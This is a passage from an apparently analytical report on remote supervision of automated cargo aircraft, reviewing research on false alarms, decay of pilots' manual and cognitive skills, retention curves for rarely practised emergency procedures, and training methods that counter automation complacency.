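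Making the aircraft more reliable makes each alarm less likely to be real, unless the alarm improves too. Suppose a supervisor oversees 3,000 aircraft-hours a year, dangerous failures occur once per 10,000 hours, and an alarm catches all of them but also sounds falsely once per 1,000 hours. The supervisor hears three false alarms a year and 0.3 real ones, so about one alarm in 11 is real. If engineers make the aircraft ten times more reliable without improving the alarm, only about one in 101 is real. They would have to cut false alarms tenfold to keep the proportion at one in 11.

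Chen and colleagues say a high rate of false alarms is the most likely cause when people distrust automation and stop using it. But *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to comply with false alarms from software that was usually reliable. A supervisor might then divert a healthy aircraft because the system that raised the alarm had never been wrong before.

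The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how the supervisor has to respond. Three a year would be a minor nuisance if each only required a look at the screen, and would provide a little practice at diagnosing faults, but three unnecessary emergency landings a year would be a serious problem. Alarms with several levels can separate these cases. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" worked better than simple on-off alarms. On an aircraft, the lower level could prompt the supervisor to check a reading, and the higher level, which would call for a landing, could be held to a lower rate of false alarms.

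## Simulator tests of airline pilots who rely on automation

Alarms and explanations are useful only if the supervisor can work out what to do next. Airline pilots provide the best direct evidence on whether people keep that ability, because many have spent most of their careers supervising reliable automation.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, flying arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away instead of landing) in a NASA simulator. A second pilot did routine tasks on request but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

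The pilots flew with three automation settings. Under autoflight, the autopilot and autothrottle followed a programmed route. In the second setting, pilots flew by hand, but the autothrottle still managed the engines and a *flight director* showed which control movements to make. In the third, called "raw data", they flew by hand from the basic instruments, without a flight director.

The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale. The table shows the total number of these errors as a share of all assignments.

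| Phase | Autoflight | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 5 of 144 (3%) | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | Not tested | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | Not tested | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

Results did not differ significantly between the settings during arrivals or approaches. In missed approaches, most of the raw-data errors were speed errors. Pilots made these on 12 of 32 assignments with raw data and 2 of 32 with the flight director. The paper's text attributes the higher rate to the flight director setting, but its table shows the opposite, which is more plausible. The pilots flew fairly well with raw data, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

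The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft along its route and shows it on a map. They used radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But four failed to make a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, and the altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. Seven missed the point for starting the missed approach or announced it in the wrong place, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no errors.

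The researchers also introduced three instrument failures without warning, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have alerted the pilots.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
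| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many didn't respond well. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked them. When the stall warning first sounded, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning four or more times, and one triggered it 13 times.

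A remote supervisor whose skills had decayed but who wasn't complacent might respond similarly, seeing the fault but struggling to deal with it. We shouldn't expect supervisors to notice faults as often as these pilots did, though, because the pilots knew researchers were testing them and had to look at the instruments to fly.

### Why the hand-eye skills lasted better

Casner and colleagues think the pilots had once practised scanning instruments and moving the controls so thoroughly that these skills no longer required much conscious thought, while the cognitive skills still did. A 1971 study of people who stopped flying for four months found the same difference between the two kinds of skill. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites broader research in which skills decayed more on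 tasks that demanded more mental effort.

Feedback may also help, because a needle moves when a pilot drifts off the approach path, and the pilot can correct the error before it grows. A pilot who forgets to start a descent gets no such cue. The pilot has to remember that the descent is due, which the flight management computer normally tracks.

But the pilots had also practised some of these skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none practised navigating by beacon. Hand-eye skills may therefore have lasted partly because the pilots still used them. The gap in error rates was also modest. Counted the same way, the pilots made 27 navigation errors in 160 opportunities (17%), against 34 errors in 336 (10%) when hand flying on raw data. The navigation errors look more serious than the rates suggest, since missing a descent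 by thousands of feet is much worse than being 12 knots too fast.

The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can't show how much anyone's skill had declined. The evidence that they were once good at navigating by beacon is mostly their own report that they had plenty of training in it.

### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20.0% of the time under autoflight, 11.7% when flying by hand with the flight director and 6.9% on raw data. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during quiet periods when automation was supposed to free them to plan ahead.

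Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (0.76), but they did not make more errors when flying by hand. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight while the automation is on lose the skills they would need without it. If so, a remote supervisor could preserve some skill by following what the aircraft is doing and checking its decisions.

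The correlations don't establish this, because less attentive people might both daydream more and make more mistakes without having lost any skill. The correlations are also imprecise. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the navigation correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The effect of automation on wandering thoughts is easier to believe, because the researchers compared the same pilots under different settings. It also fits the distraction that Hart recorded in her four-hour simulation.

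### Recent practice and total experience

If lack of practice causes skills to fade, pilots who have recently flown by hand should do better than equally experienced pilots who haven't. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested this with 66 volunteer pilots from one airline. They flew a Boeing 737 simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was too low for them to land, so they also had to fly a missed approach.

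Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of the pilots' performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier speed on the test approach. After controlling for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and speed variability was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19% of the remaining variation. Hours on older, less automated aircraft were somewhat related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how closely they held their path and speed.

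The evidence that recent practice maintains flying skill is weaker than that correlation alone suggests. Only two of Ebbatson's 14 measures of how well pilots held their path, altitude and speed were significantly related to recent practice. The correlation may also arise because more skilled pilots choose to fly by hand more often.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) avoids the problem of volunteers by using 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline. The pilots flew an approach without an autopilot or flight director. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) gives details of the same pilots.

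| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Whether pilots flew long haul or short haul was the best predictor of how far they strayed from the approach path, with long-haul pilots straying further. Age can't easily explain this, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers.

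*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, reports effect sizes for 57 pilots, probably from an earlier stage of the same research. Long-haul captains strayed about two and a half times as far sideways as short-haul first officers and more than twice as far vertically. These effects were large (r = 0.73 and 0.74), but the researchers deliberately compared the two most different groups, so the effects look larger than they would across all pilots. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded licence-test limits, compared with two of the 30 first officers. That difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07), but the difference in average deviations almost certainly isn't.

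The long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the short-haul pilots' A320. Airbus designed the two to handle similarly, but the aircraft may still account for part of the difference between the groups. Strategy may matter too, since long-haul pilots were more likely to hold a steady sideways offset than to keep correcting it. Both groups flew highly automated aircraft, so the comparison is mainly between pilots who land often and pilots who rarely do. That comparison still seems relevant to remote supervisors, who might never land an aircraft.

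These results are compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding that hand-eye skills were mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large errors, so they could have missed a loss of precision that the Airbus researchers detected by measuring every small deviation. However, Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports that when thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline transport licence, though they believed they were still highly skilled. If remote supervisors are equally overconfident, a company can't rely on them to ask for more practice when they need it.

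### What accident reports can show

Two accidents did much to draw attention to manual flying. In 2009, Air France flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. In 2013, Asiana flight 214 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco after a pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control.

French investigators published their final report on flight 447 in 2012. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that European and US regulators both called for more manual flying practice in 2013. The US report on Asiana followed in 2014 and reinforced a concern that regulators already had. In 2017, the US regulator encouraged pilots to disconnect the autopilot during normal flights when it was safe.

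Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite both accidents as signs of poor manual skill. But *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a set of NASA slides, cites Asiana 214 as an example of a crew that lost awareness of what was happening. Practice at moving the controls won't help a pilot who hasn't noticed that the speed is falling.

Investigators can often establish that a crew handled an aircraft badly, but to show that the crew's skills had decayed, they would also need to know how well the same pilots used to fly. And because they mostly study flights that went wrong, they can't tell how many other crews with just as little practice coped with a similar problem. Ebbatson describes one such crew, who disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand after a computer fault pitched their Airbus A330 sharply nose-down. Investigators praised their flying.

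Accident counts don't clearly separate poor manual skill from poor monitoring. Leonidov found 73 cases of loss of control between 2010 and 2024, and 41 of them (56%) involved poor manual skill, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. A pilot who flies well by hand could still recognize a problem late because of poor monitoring. Leonidov acknowledges that it is hard to isolate the effect of skill erosion on accident rates. He bases his model of forgetting on a 30% decline in cognitive skill over four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. They don't report that figure and didn't measure change over time, so training intervals based on it deserve little weight.

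Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that manual skills are declining even among experienced instructors. This finding is based on a survey and field observations rather than flying tests. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots also thought automation had made their manual flying worse.

### Skills that a supervisor never learned

The 747 pilots had done 73% of their flying in aircraft with flight management computers, which leaves roughly 4,800 hours each without one. A new remote supervisor may have no such hours. If that person can't work out where an aircraft should be without the computer, it is because they never learned how, rather than because the skill decayed.

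Friedrich (2021) cites a 1995 warning that pilots who begin their training on highly automated flight decks might never develop extensive manual skills. Macnamara and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI assistants, which might cause experts to lose skills and prevent learners from developing them. Based on theory rather than experiment, they expect learners with a good assistant to improve quickly and outperform learners without one, then do worse when the assistant is unavailable.

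Even experienced pilots may have gaps like this. The NASA slides point out that airlines have pilots practise only one example of each kind of abnormal event, so pilots may never learn to handle variations. This might explain why the 747 pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training dealt with the simulated failures no better than the others.

The results from Ebbatson and the Airbus researchers have little direct relevance to aircraft with no manual mode, and a supervisor would rarely have to navigate without a map. The instrument failures are more relevant, because a supervisor may have to decide which of two conflicting altitude readings to believe and what to command while still unsure.

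However, flying by hand might help people learn those cognitive skills in the first place. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed described using detailed mental models to predict what their aircraft would do. If CARGO7 is high and fast ten miles from the runway, an experienced pilot may realise immediately that it can't slow down and descend in time. A supervisor might learn this by watching many simulated approaches and predicting what happens next, but none of these studies tested people who had learned only that way. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots mastered the skills initially and may not hold if training changes.

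A company could test supervisors when they qualify and again a year later to distinguish skills that decayed from skills that were never learned. Suppose one supervisor diagnoses nine out of ten simulated faults at first and six a year later, while another diagnoses six both times. A single test after a year would give them the same score. More frequent practice should help the supervisor whose score fell, but the other needs better initial training rather than a refresher course.

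## Retention studies of rarely practised emergency procedures

Researchers who study forgetting use a stricter version of this before-and-after test. They train people to a set standard, let weeks or months pass without practice, then test them again, ideally without warning, and measure how far their scores have dropped. A study of remote supervision would need to find out how many people who could deal with a lost link on the day they qualified could still do it on a night shift a year or two later.

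### How researchers measure forgetting

An unannounced retention test is more like a real emergency, because people can revise for a test they expect. The results also depend on which attempt researchers count, because people relearn quickly. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviews decades of retention research, including a tracking experiment in which people regained the skill they had lost by the second or third attempt. Averaging several attempts therefore overstates retention for a supervisor, who gets only one attempt at a forced landing.

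Testing the same people repeatedly causes a similar problem, because each test is also practice. In a two-year study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, researchers gave relatively inexperienced private pilots flight checks 8, 16 and 24 months after they qualified. This allowed the researchers to follow each pilot's progress, but the later results may be better than those of pilots who had no checks in between.

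A *retention curve* shows how performance changes with time since the last practice. Two common forms are:

- Exponential: R(t) = R₀ × e^(−λt)
- Power law: R(t) = R₀ × (1 + t)^(−b)

Here R₀ is performance at the end of training, t is the time since then, and λ or b sets the speed of forgetting. On an exponential curve, people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every month. On a power curve, that fraction shrinks over time, so someone who still has a skill after a year will probably keep most of it for another year. The two curves can be almost identical for the first few months and very different after two years. Most experiments last only days or weeks, so a forecast for someone who hasn't used a procedure for two years depends heavily on which formula is used.

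In the exponential formula, R can mean either an average level of skill or the share of people who pass a test. Leonidov uses the formula for a notional level of pilot skill and treats 80% of the original level as the minimum acceptable. If a group's average skill falls to 80%, nearly everyone might pass or nearly everyone might fail, depending on the pass mark. A company mainly needs to know the share who pass.

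### Flying, spaceflight and first aid

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer ran the 1971 flying study mentioned earlier. Gawron describes a 1960 report that appears to cover the same experiment. People practised instrument flying for either five or ten trials and came back 120 days later. They had lost more skill in procedures than in controlling the aircraft, and more in emergency procedures than in those the researchers called dynamic.

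The group with ten trials always did better than the group with five. It needed more practice to regain the level it had reached by the end of training, but not more in proportion to its original training. The 1971 research measured forgetting over four months after a small amount of training. Regulators used it as guidance when they set minimum recent experience for pilots, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

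Sitterley and Berge found a similar pattern in 1972, when people flew a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit and handled emergencies after gaps of one to six months. Their control of the vehicle declined only moderately over the first three months, but their performance on procedures was already much worse after one month and fell sharply again at four.

However, people don't always forget procedures quickly. In another study that Gawron reviews, people learned to run a paint conveyor, a task with 83 sequential steps and 24 numerical settings, and showed no significant loss after 70 days. Prophet concluded in a 1976 review that procedures and continuous control do not fundamentally differ once researchers account for how well organised the task is. If so, people may forget emergency procedures quickly because many are arbitrary lists, which designers could improve.

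Basic life support, which includes resuscitation, is a well-known example of a rarely used emergency skill. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first aid and basic life support test two years after certification. We can't tell from this result when they lost the skill. If all of them could have passed at the start, an exponential curve ending at 5% would have 69% still competent at three months, 47% at six and 22% at twelve. A power curve ending at the same point would have 28%, 16% and 9%. A hospital would probably want refresher training within months in either case, but on the power curve most students would have lost the skill before a three-month refresher.

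### Combining many studies

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the best-known meta-analysis of forgetting, combined 178 results. It measured loss in standard deviations (SDs). A change of −1 means that after a period without practice, the average person scored one SD below the average at the end of training, worse than about 84% of the original scores.

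Tatel later repeated the analysis for research published up to 1998, but included only skills that require a physical action. The table compares the two analyses, using Tatel's accuracy results.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: average change in SDs (results) | Tatel's repeat: average change in SDs (results) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About a week or less | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
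| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column forms a sensible retention curve, probably because researchers studied different tasks and people at different intervals. The 1998 figures, for example, show better retention after two months than after two weeks. Both columns show large losses after six months, but Arthur and colleagues had only three results for gaps of more than a year.

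The 1998 paper is also inconsistent about those long gaps, giving the change as −1.27 in its table and −1.4 in its abstract. Its discussion puts the average participant after a year at less than 92% of their earlier level, which sounds like a loss of only 8%. This looks like a slip, because a change of −1.4 means that about 92% of the original scores were higher than the average participant's score after a year, which is a far larger loss.

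Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). Accuracy declined much more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). If this applies to supervisors, those who are out of practice might still respond quickly but make more mistakes. Fixed sequences such as preflight checks held up better (−0.71) than continuous tasks such as tracking (−1.04), the opposite of what the researchers expected and of what Mengelkoch's group had found. These averages combine gaps of all lengths, so some of the differences could come from how long people went without practice.

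For his main analysis, Tatel added the many studies published since 1998. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by about 0.06. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. So if training raised a supervisor's accuracy score from 50 to 90, it would fall to about 70 after six or seven months without practice. This may be optimistic for a supervisor, since the analysis leaves out purely mental skills such as diagnosing a fault.

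### What slows forgetting

*Overlearning* means continuing to practise after the first success. If someone needs ten attempts to do a procedure without error, five more attempts are 50% overlearning. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of it. In *Effects of Training Task Repetition on Retention and Transfer of Maintenance Skill*, Hagman found that repeating a maintenance task during training improved retention, and that three repetitions worked best in his conditions. Overlearning made little difference in Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis, but 83% of the results included no information about it.

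There is some disagreement about whether extra training slows forgetting or only raises the skill people start with. Prophet thought that how much people forget depends mainly on how long they go without practice, not on their initial skill. But in a 1968 simulation of space missions, people who had 60 training trials lost twice as much skill as those who had 120. Extra training should help a supervisor either way, because someone who starts far above the pass mark can forget quite a lot and still pass.

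How fast people forget a procedure also depends on its design. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) gave US Army trainers a way to estimate how fast soldiers would forget a task. The trainer answers up to ten questions about the task and adds up the points. A higher total means slower forgetting, and a table converts it into the predicted share of soldiers who could still do the task correctly after up to a year. The researchers used field tests of soldiers to develop and check the method.

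A task with one step gets 25 points for length, and one with more than ten steps gets none. A task gets up to 22 points for what the manual calls built-in logic, meaning steps that help people tell whether they are doing the task correctly. Changing a tyre has some built-in logic because a leftover part reveals a mistake. A written aid earns the most points: 56 if a soldier could do the whole task correctly from the aid alone, 25 if it leaves out a little information, and 2 if it has larger gaps.

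This method can give a rough score for a supervisor's lost-link procedure. Suppose the procedure has six to ten steps in a fixed order, few of which reveal mistakes. The time limit is generous, but the procedure needs some complex judgement and involves four to eight fairly difficult facts, such as which contingency plan the aircraft will fly.

| Version of the procedure | Score |
| --- | --- |
| From memory | 93 |
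| With a very good checklist that leaves a few facts to remember | 124 |
| With a complete checklist | 151 |
| With a complete checklist but a tight time limit, as in a forced landing | 116 |

In the manual's example, a task scores 140 and 36% of soldiers can still do it after four months. On this scale, more than 36% of supervisors would still manage the lost-link procedure with a complete checklist, but fewer would from memory. Fewer than 36% would manage a forced landing, even with the checklist, because of the time limit. These comparisons are rough because the Army developed the method in the 1980s for soldiers' tasks.

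Having software display the lost-link checklist as soon as the link drops is probably the cheapest improvement a company can make. The supervisor still has to recognise the problem when the software fails to detect it. Rose and colleagues also warn that written aids help less with difficult thinking than with memorised steps.

In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell more slowly on tasks with more components, which complicates the advice to keep procedures short. People also retained real-world skills better than laboratory ones. Real-world tasks tend to be more complex, and people often learn them more thoroughly, which may explain both results. These results do not show that adding steps to a checklist makes it easier to remember.

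### How many supervisors would still get it right

Tatel's accuracy estimates can give a rough forecast of how well supervisors will handle either a lost link or a forced landing. Suppose 90% of supervisors perform the procedure correctly at the end of training, and their scores follow a bell curve whose spread doesn't change. The pass mark is then 1.28 standard deviations below the average. If the average falls by d standard deviations, the share who still pass is Φ(1.28 − d), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Tatel's model predicts that d will be 0.48 after three months, 0.72 after six, 1.18 after twelve and 2.12 after twenty-four.

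The table compares this forecast with exponential and power curves that also start at 90% and pass through the same six-month figure. The last row uses Tatel's model again, but with 99% of supervisors competent at first.

| Curve and share competent at first | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tatel's model, 90% | 79% | 71% | 54% | 20% |
| Exponential, 90% | 80% | 71% | 56% | 35% |
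| Power law, 90% | 76% | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| Tatel's model, 99% | 97% | 95% | 87% | 58% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the first six months, but after two years three times as many supervisors are still competent under the power law as under Tatel's model. Better initial training, shown in the last row, makes nearly as much difference, even though that row assumes the same amount of forgetting as the first.

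It is hard to say which curve is right. Tatel's model assumes that the average score falls by the same amount every month. He also tried curved lines, which fit the accuracy results better but not the speed results. However, the curves implied that people would at some point regain skill without practising, so he kept the straight line. Oddly, the straight line implies that people are already a quarter of a standard deviation worse at a gap of zero. This might reflect rapid early forgetting, as on a power curve, or people may just be clumsy on their first attempt after a break.

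Too few studies lasted long enough to settle this. Of the 493 time gaps in Tatel's collection, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Even if the straight line is right, the uncertainty in its slope alone would put the two-year figure between about 9% and 34%.

Retention probably depends at least as much on the procedure as on the time since practice. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between studies that measured accuracy. Tatel's model implies that about 76% of supervisors would still be competent after four months, compared with 36% of soldiers in the Army manual's example. A company that applied the average retention curve to a hard procedure could therefore badly misjudge retention within a few months.

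### From a test to a real lost link

None of these studies followed remote supervisors, and most of the tests were probably easier than a real emergency. A tester usually tells people which procedure to perform, but a supervisor may first have to work out whether CARGO7 has lost its link or the display has frozen, perhaps while rerouting CARGO4. Rose and colleagues told trainers to rate each task as soldiers would do it in a test, not in operations.

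People also usually took the second test under the same conditions as the first. In the 1998 meta-analysis, the average change was −0.94 across the 174 results where the conditions stayed the same and −2.07 across the four where they changed. Four results are far too few to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that someone who can still do a procedure in the training room might not manage it on shift.

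Real supervisors could do better than the forecast because of other differences. They would handle reroutes and radio calls that use some of the same knowledge, and in Tatel's analysis, occasional chances to perform a skill slowed the loss of accuracy. Professionals might also overlearn emergency procedures much more thoroughly than students in an experiment.

A company could reduce the uncertainty by training volunteers on its own procedure and testing them after a long gap. At one year, it would need about 130 people to reliably distinguish Tatel's forecast of 54% from the power law's 66%. At two years, when the forecasts are 20% and 61%, about ten people would be enough. The volunteers couldn't supervise aircraft in the meantime, since the test works only if they get no practice.

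## Training trials and what they offer remote supervisors

A supervisor who remembers the lost-link procedure still has to notice that CARGO7 needs it. Refresher training mostly helps with remembering. Some other kinds of training change how often people check the automation, or how well they cope when a problem looks different from the one they rehearsed.

| Remedy | Mainly improves | Who has tried it |
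| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting the automation fail during training | Attention | Engineering students |
| Handing an automated task back for a few minutes | Attention | People in a flight simulation |
| Inserting fake events into live work | Attention, with a little practice at responding | Airport baggage screeners |
| Making simulated emergencies varied and unpredictable | Skill | Airline pilots; NASA drone operators, in part |
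| Holding shorter, more frequent practice sessions | Skill | Not tested in NASA's course, where instructors only noticed forgetting between sessions |

NASA's operators are the only people in the table who were learning to operate aircraft remotely, and NASA did not design their course as an experiment.

### Letting the automation fail during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people check more carefully once they have seen automation fail. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that ran by itself. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also click on gauges and graphs to check for themselves.

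All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for one group but silently missed two of the ten for the other. After each training session, the experimenter told students how well they had detected the faults.

In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The groups had only about ten people each, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Students who had experienced misses also looked up more information while the aid was reporting no faults, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other group.

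When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well (18% and 22% missed it). The warned students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others learned in training. In a job with frequent failures, the training would be less valuable because people would soon learn the same lesson at work. But a remote supervisor might face only one serious failure in a career, so the training needs to improve how people handle the first one.

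The training did not help students reject bad advice. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had looked at only about 60% of the information they needed to verify the earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Those students later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

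People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed during training. A company would have to show its supervisors a missed alert, a bad reroute and a frozen position display separately, since seeing one may not make them check for the others. It can't show them failures that nobody has thought of, so the training would probably protect least against those.

More checking doesn't always help, either. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar task and stopped the simulation once each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven accepted it. Six had skipped some of the relevant readings, but the other five had opened every one. When the researchers asked what those readings showed, four of the five seemed not to have properly taken them in. A log of a supervisor's clicks would not reveal this problem, because it would show only that every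 reading had been opened.

Half of these students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Of those 44, 2 accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. This suggests that experiencing bad advice can reduce errors as well as increase checking, although the result is borderline (p ≈ 0.05 in an exact test).

Remote supervisors could easily have this kind of training, since it needs only a simulator in which the software can fail without warning. The main uncertainty is how long the benefit lasts. In the two-hour part of the experiment, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings, against 92% for the others, and the gap did not narrow significantly over 20 correct diagnoses. If an aircraft's software makes ten decisions an hour, a supervisor would see about 10,000 correct ones in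 a 1,000-hour year.

### Why reviews of the research sound more pessimistic

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that automation bias persists despite training and instructions. The Berlin trials are mostly consistent with these conclusions, although they seem to contradict them.

Practice usually means more time with automation that works. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that each correct recommendation raises trust, which leads people to check less, and that when nothing bad happens, they learn that checking less is fine. This could explain why people in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments got worse at monitoring as they gained experience. Practice with automation that fails should have the opposite effect. However, the Berlin data do not clearly support the idea that people check less as correct recommendations accumulate.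 Among students who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only 3 of 22 after 20.

The trial results on instructions are consistent with the review. Every student in the 2008 experiment was warned that the aid could fail, but most of those who received only the warning still missed its first failure. A briefing that tells supervisors to stay alert is probably almost useless on its own.

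Training in the trials also reduced complacency without eliminating it, and the trials tracked the effect over hours rather than years. People who choose to check more often may still lose concentration on a quiet night.

### Handing a task back for a few minutes

If training wears off, a company could try to restore attention during the shift. Bainbridge suggested letting operators briefly control the process by hand each shift, mainly to preserve their skill. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a similar break from automation also improves monitoring.

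Their participants did much the same tasks as in the 1993 experiment for three 30-minute sessions, with automation again monitoring the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. The automation stayed on throughout for the control groups.

Every group caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for a period, and both caught significantly more failures once the automation was back on. The experiment ran for only about 40 more minutes, so it can't show how often a supervisor would need to repeat the manual period.

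*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this trial, among several, to support a broader claim that adaptive automation improves performance and maintains skills that would otherwise deteriorate. The trial was a 90-minute monitoring experiment, so it is poor evidence for the claim about skills, which usually take much longer to fade.

Supervisors without a control stick could use this remedy too, because the task that people took back was detecting faults. For ten minutes, the software could hide its health alerts for CARGO12 while the supervisor checked the aircraft's fuel, link and navigation directly. The software would keep monitoring the aircraft and sound the alert if the supervisor missed a fault. The supervisor could also predict the aircraft's next turn or descent before the display showed it, which would exercise some of the knowledge needed to recognise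 an incorrect manoeuvre.

In the 1992 report on the same kind of simulation, a fault occurred about every 38 seconds, so ten minutes at the gauges provided plenty of practice at spotting faults. But ten minutes with a very reliable aircraft would almost always contain no faults, and the supervisor might learn only that checking is pointless.

### Inserting fake events into live shifts

Fake faults would give the supervisor something to find. Airports already use fake threats with baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener presses a button to report it. The software then displays a message that the image was fake or that the screener missed it. It also records every hit and miss, so the airport can measure each screener's detection rate during normal work.

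Bainbridge warned that faked failures would damage operators' trust in the system. The Berlin results suggest that she was right, but that some loss of trust may be beneficial if supervisors trust the software more than they should. When the aid failed at the start of the session, students' trust dropped sharply, recovered slowly over the next hour and a half, and never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. But they also checked more and accepted less bad advice.

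Those students had no reason to think the failure was a test, though. A supervisor who knows about fake events might come to distrust the alarms instead of the aircraft. The supervisor of three aircraft in the earlier example sees 0.3 real failures a year. If the company inserts a fake one every month, about 98% of the failures are fake. Anyone who noticed this would be tempted to treat a real emergency as another test.

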